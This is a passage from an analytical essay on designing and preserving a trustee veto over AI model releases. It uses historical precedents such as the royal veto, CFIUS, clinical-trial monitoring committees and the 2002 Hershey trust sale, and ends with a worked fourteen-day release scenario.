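Jefferson gave several reasons why this was a good bill to veto. It had passed by only one vote in the Senate and two in the House, so a veto would not offend a large majority. He thought the public would welcome a veto that defended the constitution. People could also understand the rule that a single ratio should apply to every state, which mattered because they "cannot approve what they do not understand".

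Trustees of an AI developer could look for a similar first case, such as a release that skipped tests the company had promised to run, because employees and judges can check a broken promise more easily than an estimate of catastrophic risk. But the trustees don't control the order in which problems arise, and the first serious one may depend on evidence that only a few researchers can assess. They also shouldn't invent a case. Jefferson put the danger of disuse first among his six reasons, but he also had a real objection to the bill. Trustees who blocked a harmless product to look firm would be misusing their power and would deserve to lose in court.

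### Powers that lapsed

The British monarch must still assent to each bill before it becomes law. Historians usually date the last refusal to 1708, when Queen Anne rejected a bill on the Scottish militia, though Teaching American History's *Elliot's Debates* puts it in 1692. The same collection says that kings no longer needed the veto, because they could use money and influence to stop bills they disliked and have their ministers change the others. Hamilton also thought a king would try to block a bill before it reached him.

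On that account, the royal veto first fell out of use because the king had enough influence to make refusals unnecessary. Ministers later came to depend on Parliament instead of the monarch, and took over that influence. By then nobody alive had seen a monarch refuse a bill, and Parliament never had to abolish the power. Vermeule, in *Conventions in Court*, describes the result as a constitutional convention, an unwritten but obligatory rule, under which the monarch acts only on ministers' advice.

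Canada's example suggests that using a veto is not enough to preserve it. The constitution of 1867 lets the federal cabinet annul a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments did so more than a hundred times, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 1938 that the power still existed, but no government has used it since 1943. Courts could already strike down laws that exceeded a province's powers, so ministers probably had less reason to take the blame for annulling them.

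The American veto survived a long period of early disuse. John Adams and Jefferson, whose consecutive presidencies lasted 12 years, never vetoed a bill, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Washington Vetos Bill On Apportioning House*, though Jefferson had urged Washington to use the power. Chervinsky thinks the veto might have come to seem "quaint" if Washington hadn't set the precedent. That can't be proved, but Washington's example meant that later presidents didn't have to justify using a veto at all.

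Scholars disagree about whether a legal power can lapse through disuse. Some legal systems recognise desuetude, the principle that long neglect can end a law. Peter Suber's *Section 19* notes that lawyers have debated whether desuetude could apply to American constitutional rules, and describes a court that upheld an old law but recast the issue as one of fairness and notice to the defendant. Issacharoff and Morrison's *Constitution by Convention* explores how settled practice shapes constitutional meaning, and quotes the view that practice can give meaning to the text but can't replace it. Prakash's reply, *Against Constitution by Convention*, interprets that paper as defending constitutional amendment through practice, and objects that officials shouldn't gain powers nobody gave them.

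A veto in a company's charter or a contract seems less likely to lapse through disuse than a constitutional one. India's Supreme Court upheld a power in Tata Sons' articles that the company had never used, and the European Court of Justice approved Belgium's unused golden shares. But a company that had spent years and billions relying on its trustees not using their veto might argue that a sudden veto was unfair. Founders can weaken that argument with a clause stating that the trustees don't give up a power by not using it.

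Such a clause can't change what employees and investors regard as normal. A veto can also continue in practice after losing its legal force. Congress used to reserve the right to cancel particular executive decisions without passing a new law, and the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that Congress had failed to use the veto effectively before the ruling, and that a version of it survives in practice despite the ruling.

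### Ways to keep a veto usable

The most direct remedy is routine sign-off, in which the company needs the trustees' decision on every major AI model, so refusal is one of two ordinary answers. OpenAI's leaders already brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations before major releases. But people who approve ten releases in a row may approve the eleventh from habit, and in the model above, each risky approval makes a veto less believable. CFIUS's record suggests that a reviewer can mostly say yes and still be taken seriously, since only about 4% of its 2025 notices ended with a blocked or abandoned deal.

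CFIUS also gives companies a reason to ask early. A deal it has cleared is generally safe from later review, while companies can be ordered to unwind a deal they never submitted. A similar promise from trustees would encourage a developer to consult them before spending money on a training run. The promise would need an exception for dangers that appear during training, because CFIUS's own exceptions, mainly for false information and broken agreements, wouldn't cover them.

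Hamilton recommended a weaker veto because officials would use it more readily. He argued that a president who was afraid to kill a law alone might still return it for reconsideration. A trust could have a similar power to impose a 30-day delay, which it could extend by a larger majority. Kolter's two requests for delay fit this pattern. A company may wait out the delay, so the power to extend it matters.

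The trustees could rehearse the veto once a year by ordering a real training run to stop for a day, on a date agreed with the engineers. They would find out whether they can reach each other, whether the lawyers have an order ready to send, and whether staff can halt a run without losing work. Washington's advisers had to work out the procedure for his first veto while the bill was waiting. However, a planned one-day stop doesn't test whether the trustees could withstand angry investors, and managers might treat it as a routine exercise.

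A default-no rule goes furthest, because the company may not proceed until the trustees consent. Timid trustees can then block a model by doing nothing, and managers who want a release have to persuade them. The Reuters trustees' limit on shareholdings worked this way until they made an exception for the Thomson family, so the rule protects less well when the argument for consent is strong. The company could also fairly complain if a release were blocked because trustees were ill or a seat was empty. The American president must announce a decision on a foreign deal within 15 days, and trustees could face a similar deadline, with silence still counting as refusal.

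Any of these would be easier to judge if the company published yearly figures for models submitted, changed, delayed, withdrawn and refused, much as CFIUS does for foreign investments.

### Whether frequent use invites abolition

Each use of a veto annoys the people who could abolish it, so some people would keep it for emergencies. If every contested refusal carried a 10% chance of provoking abolition (another illustrative figure), the veto would have an 81% chance of surviving two refusals but only a 48% chance of surviving seven. Two early refusals may be worth that risk if they convince managers that the trustees will use the veto. Seven disputes over minor features probably aren't, and trustees who expect a dangerous model in a few years have good reason to save their authority for it.

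The risk also depends on who can abolish the power. The Reuters trustees could be firm because nobody can change their deed without their consent. At Anthropic, the founders and employees can apparently overrule the trustees, and a pause would annoy them more than anyone else.

New York's early experience with a veto was mixed. Hamilton wrote that the state had used its veto freely and often with success, and that some of its fiercest opponents had become admirers. The governor shared the power with senior judges on the Council of Revision. In 1821, after complaints that the judges were meddling in politics, a convention abolished the council but gave the veto to the governor alone. The founders of an AI developer could likewise keep their trust but press for more agreeable trustees, which would attract less attention than abolishing the trust.

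## Choosing and equipping trustees to hold a pause veto

Founders can weaken a veto by pressing for agreeable trustees, so the rules for choosing trustees matter as much as the wording of the veto power. Most of these rules have to balance trustees' independence from the company against their knowing enough about it to judge its models.

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. In many clinical trials, none of the patients, the doctors or the company paying for the trial is allowed to know how the new drug is performing until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the results during the trial and can recommend stopping. Advisers to the US National Heart Institute proposed such committees in 1967 because they thought the people running a trial couldn't judge its early results objectively. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft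 guide from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes how they should work. The draft isn't in force, and the final version will replace a 2006 guide, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*.

### Who chooses the trustees, and for how long

A drug company usually appoints the committee that can recommend stopping its trial. That is tolerable in medicine because a regulator examines the results before anyone can sell the drug. An AI developer in the United States faces no such examination, so if it appointed its own trustees, it could pick people unlikely to use the veto.

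Trustees who choose their own successors are harder for the company to control, though they tend to pick people like themselves. Anthropic's trustees choose their successors but must consult the directors and the chief executive about each one, as Morley and colleagues explain. Consultation can reveal that nobody at the company could work with a candidate, but it also lets managers talk the trustees out of appointing someone who would ask awkward questions.

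Outside bodies could choose some of the trustees, as press organisations do at Reuters. For example, a national academy of sciences might choose two of five. It might choose badly, or for political reasons, but its trustees would be a minority. If the other three grew too close to the company, they still couldn't fill the whole trust with people who agreed with them.

Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. This makes it equally easy to drop a careless trustee and one who has recently forced an expensive pause. It also leaves little time to learn the job. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, had left by October. A nonrenewable five-year term, with one trustee replaced each year, would give trustees time to learn and no reason to seek reappointment. The trust would then need a way to remove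 a trustee for misconduct.

### Expertise, money and opinions

The FDA recommends that a clinical trial's monitoring committee include doctors from the relevant specialty and a statistician, plus an ethicist when the trial is unusually risky. A trust with five seats could have two people able to criticise a safety test, a lawyer, someone from national security or public policy, and someone who has run a large organisation. One technical trustee would be too few, because that person might be ill or have a conflict of interest.

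Founders who prefer trustees with broad judgment, supported by technical advisers the trustees hire, still need at least one trustee who can follow the argument when those advisers disagree.

Members of a monitoring committee should have no continuing financial ties to the company, apart from their fee, or to its direct competitors. The same rule would suit AI trustees, since someone with shares in a rival would profit from a pause. Trustees who run charities also need a rule about donations, because Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity and some of it could go to the trustees' own organizations.

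FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment under test to a trial's monitoring committee. Applying that advice literally to AI trustees would exclude many of the people who know most about the risks, such as Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation. A monitoring committee compares groups of patients, so it can do without members' prior opinions. But AI trustees may have to judge a danger that has never occurred, and anyone who has studied it for years will have an opinion. A narrower rule would exclude only people who have promised to approve or block a developer's models regardless of the test results.

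Trustees' pay should cover the weeks of work that a serious review takes. The company should pay it in cash, at a rate it can't change alone. Very high fees would make trustees who depended on them afraid of losing their seats.

### Vacancies and removal

If the charter requires three of the five trustees to vote for a pause, each vacancy makes a pause harder to order. Requiring only a majority of serving trustees solves this, but if three were serving, two people could halt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A better remedy is a reserve trustee, already briefed and free of conflicts of interest, who takes over within days. The FDA suggests that a committee's quorum rules specify which kinds of expertise must be present, as well as how many members.

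The charter also has to say what happens when a vote is tied, as the split between the Tata trustees showed. For a short hold, a tie should probably delay the model, because the company loses only a few weeks if the worry is unfounded.

Trustees are most at risk of removal just after an unpopular decision. The charter could allow removal only for serious misconduct, as decided by a court, and forbid any change to the trust's powers during a pause and for six months afterwards. Because reckless trustees could do a lot of damage in that time, a court should be able to cancel an order they gave in bad faith, without changing the trustees' powers.

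### What trustees need in order to decide

A clinical trial's monitoring committee sees results that the drug company can't see. An AI company runs its own tests and knows the results before its trustees do, so the trustees need rules that a medical committee can mostly do without.

The company should tell the trustees before it starts any training run above a fixed size. The FDA notes that a committee monitoring a short clinical trial can do little unless the trial plan includes pauses, for instance before doctors raise the dose. A developer could similarly pause for review each time a training run reached a set amount of computing.

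**Test results and staff.** Anthropic's agreement with its trustees lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for, so it would be safer for the company to send them all results of certain tests, including failures, when managers receive them. Trustees should also be able to interview staff without a manager in the room, and the company should promise not to punish anyone for what they say.

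For clinical trials, FDA recommends that a statistician from outside both the sponsoring company and the data monitoring committee prepare the committee's confidential reports. A trust could similarly keep its own evaluator under contract, with permanent access to the AI company's models. The company should deposit a year of the trust's expenses in advance so that it can't cut off funding during a dispute.

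Giving outsiders access to a model makes leaks more likely, and a stolen model could be as dangerous as a released one. The evaluator should therefore work on the company's own machines. Clinical trial monitoring committees hold an open session with the sponsor, then discuss the confidential results without it. Trustees could do the same, then publish their decision and reasons without the technical details.

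Trustees are more likely to be sued for pausing than for failing to pause, so the company should pay for their defence and any damages if they acted honestly, and should keep doing so after they leave. This protection makes it hard to punish trustees who are honest but lazy, so someone else needs the right to ask a court to replace them.

### The Hershey sale of 2002

Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left the controlling shares in his company to a trust that runs a boarding school for needy children. In 2002 the trust held 77% of the company's votes and had more than half of its money in the company. The trustees decided to sell so that a bad year for chocolate couldn't hurt the school. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, trace the events that followed day by day. When news of the plan broke on 25 July, the share price rose from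 $62.50 to $78.30. Residents of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs and began a campaign called "Derail the Sale".

Mike Fisher, the state's attorney general, was running for governor. His office had earlier urged the trust to diversify, but he now opposed the sale. On 23 August he asked a court to stop the trustees from committing to any buyer, and 12 days later the judge did so. Fisher had to show that the harm was likely enough to investigate and that nobody could undo a sale, but he didn't have to prove that a sale would cost jobs. *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), the majority opinion of an appeal court, upheld the order, partly because a completed sale would have ended the case before any court had decided it.

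The trustees abandoned the sale the day before that ruling. They met for ten hours on 17 September and voted ten to seven to reject every bid, including one of $12.5 billion from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. Two months later Fisher announced that ten of the 17 trustees would leave, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale.

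In this case, one outside official with a clear right to sue stopped the trustees in under two weeks, even though the trust deed gave them full power over investments. Ben & Jerry's directors spent far longer in court before learning that they couldn't sue on the company's behalf. If an AI developer's trustees approved a dangerous model, or the company ignored their refusal, an enforcer like Fisher might be the only person able to act in time.

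It is less clear that Fisher used the power well. The deed named the school as the trust's purpose, but he went to court mainly to protect the town. Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost the trust about $850 million and shareholders as a whole $2.7 billion. They based those figures on price movements around a few dates, and keeping the shares may not have hurt the school much. The judge noted that the school had always had enough money, and in 2016 the company received a bid of $23 billion. Fisher's case for protecting the town was also weaker than it looked, because Wrigley had promised to keep the local factories open, and Hershey announced layoffs in 2007 even though the sale had been blocked.

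Judge Pellegrini objected in dissent that the attorney general was acting as a co-trustee and could do the same to any charity in the state. An AI developer's charter could meet that objection by limiting the enforcer to asking a court to put a short hold on a model or to replace trustees who neglect the trust's purpose. An elected enforcer may put votes ahead of that purpose, while a private one may grow friendly with the company. Naming one of each, and letting either sue, would reduce the risk that nobody acts.

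### Drafting the veto

A monitoring committee only makes recommendations, and the drug company makes the final decision. But ignoring a warning is risky because the company must investigate the committee's safety findings and report serious ones to the regulator if the drug may be the cause. No comparable regulator backs AI trustees, so their order has to bind the AI company.

The charter should apply the veto to training and internal use as well as release, because a veto over releases alone would not have covered the Hugging Face attack. It should also cover subsidiaries and licensees. It could exempt smaller models so that trustees don't have to approve routine work.

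A charter could state that a model with a certain score on a certain test must wait. Medical trial committees similarly agree their stopping rules before they see any results, so that nobody can choose whichever rule gives the answer they want. Fixed triggers are quick to apply and easy to defend in court, and the European court approved Belgium's golden shares partly because they covered a specific list of decisions. But companies can train a model to pass a known test, and nobody can list every danger in advance, so trustees also need a general power to stop a model by majority vote, with written reasons.

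Frequent testing causes false alarms. If each of five independent checks has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. This is a reason to retest a flagged model before imposing a long pause.

The FDA accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than for stopping it because the drug works. A calculation shows how the standard of proof might vary for AI. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the cost of the harm, f the fraction of that harm a pause would prevent, and C the cost of the pause. Pausing is worthwhile if p is greater than C/(f × H). If H is 100 and the pause would prevent all the harm, a two-week pause costing 1 is justified above a 1% chance of danger, and a year's pause costing 25 is justified above a 25% chance. If the pause would prevent only half the harm because rivals would soon release something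 similar, those thresholds double to 2% and 50%.

One standard of proof can't suit both a short hold and a long pause. The judge in the Hershey dispute similarly required less proof for a temporary order than he would have for a final one. The charter must also say who has to prove what. Pennsylvania later passed a law requiring trustees who want to sell a company like Hershey over the attorney general's objection to justify the sale with "clear and convincing evidence". A charter could likewise require the developer to show that its model is safe enough, instead of requiring the trustees to show that it is dangerous.

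**Time limits and resuming.** The FDA lists several measures short of ending a trial, including a lower dose, new rules on who may take part, and a suspension until the committee has resolved a specific doubt. A pause order should state the doubt, the test that would settle it, who will run the test and when the trustees will vote again. Without those details, the engineers don't know what to fix, and the trustees may lift the pause because they are tired of arguing. The trustees should judge the result themselves instead of leaving that to the company, as happened in OpenAI's pause of September 2026.

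A time limit protects the company from trustees who never decide, but the company could use up that time by sending information late. The charter can prevent this by suspending the time limit until the information arrives.

### Fourteen days with four trustees

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 14 days. The company's charter treats a model as dangerous if it breaks into a well-defended computer network in at least 10% of attempts. The company's testers record 8 successes in 100 attempts. An outside laboratory, which gave the model more time and better tools, records 14 in 100. The company calls the laboratory's conditions unrealistic, and the laboratory replies that real attackers would have time and tools too.

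Neither test is large enough to show whether the true rate is at least 10%. With 100 attempts, 8 successes are consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 15%, and 14 successes with one between about 8% and 22%. Neither result would be enough for trustees who had to prove that the rate was at least 10%, or for a company that had to prove it was below 10%.

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Two trustees want to stop the release, one doesn't, and the fourth is inclined to trust the company unless she sees better evidence. Whether the release goes ahead depends on the trust's rules.

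- **Weak rules:** The release goes ahead unless three trustees find that the rate is at least 10%. They have no evaluator, and the company must approve their spending.
- **Strong rules:** Any result of 10% or more from a recognised laboratory holds the release for up to 30 days. The company must show that the rate is below 10%. Most of the serving trustees must agree to lift the hold early, and the trust has its own evaluator, with test conditions agreed the year before.

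| Day | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trustees receive a summary of the tests | Trustees receive the full results, and the release is on hold |
| 3 | They meet and ask for the laboratory's records | They meet and order a retest with 400 attempts |
| 7 | The company sends some of the records and withholds the rest as confidential | The evaluator is halfway through |
| 9 | The company approves money for an adviser | The evaluator shares early results with the trustees only |
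| 11 | The adviser asks for two more weeks | The evaluator reports 56 successes, or 14% |
| 13 | The vote to pause is two to two and fails | Trustees vote three to one to keep the hold |
| 14 | The company releases the model | The model stays unreleased |

Under the weak rules, a pause needed three votes however many trustees were serving, so the empty seat had the same effect as a vote for release. The fourth trustee saw something that might have changed her mind only under the strong rules. The 56 successes in 400 attempts implied a true rate between about 11% and 18%.

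The trustees then tell the company that they will lift the hold if a repeat of the test puts the whole range below 10%. The engineers restrict the model's access to hacking tools, and on day 26 the evaluator records 24 successes in 400 attempts, a range of about 4% to 9%. The company releases the safer version on day 28, two weeks late.

If the first retest had produced that result, the trustees could have lifted the hold on day 13 and the release would have been on time. So the strong rules would have put little burden on the company if its model had been safe. But the rules rely on an evaluator who can start immediately. If the trust first had to find one and agree on the test conditions, the hold might run out before the trustees had any results.

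An enforcer would have struggled to make up for the weak rules. Fisher needed 12 days to get his order against the Hershey trustees, even though newspapers had already reported the sale. An enforcer who heard about this release on day 3 and moved as fast would get an order on day 15.

### Whether trustees would be slow, unaccountable or captured

Trustees who meet every few days can't stop an attack already under way. Engineers on duty have to do that, and the charter could also let any one trustee order a stop of up to 72 hours. For planned releases and training runs, most delays come from things the company can prepare in advance, such as contracts, access and test conditions.

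The Hershey Trust's record supports the concern that trustees are unaccountable. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reported that its directors faced scrutiny that year over lavish salaries and exorbitant travel claims. Fortune (2016) added that the trust had dismissed an executive who pleaded guilty to a fraud over campaign contributions, and also its chief compliance officer after his letter about the trust's feuds leaked. The attorney general's office, which had arguably overreached in 2002, then corrected the trustees by negotiating reforms.

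Trustees with a pause veto would control far less than the Hershey trustees. They could delay a model, but they couldn't sell the company or spend its money, and each pause would expire unless they renewed it with reasons that a court could review. Delay can still do harm, for example if the model would have helped doctors find a treatment sooner, so trustees should need better evidence for a long pause than for a short one.

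Capture is the hardest of the three objections to answer. Rules on pay, terms and appointments limit what a company can offer its trustees, but they can't prevent trustees from gradually adopting the managers' view that the company has to stay ahead to keep AI safe. Such trustees could be worse than none, because the company could cite their approval as proof of safety. Letting any trustee who disagrees take the evidence to the enforcer would give partial protection, because managers who wanted a risky model approved quietly would have to persuade every trustee, including the two chosen by outsiders.
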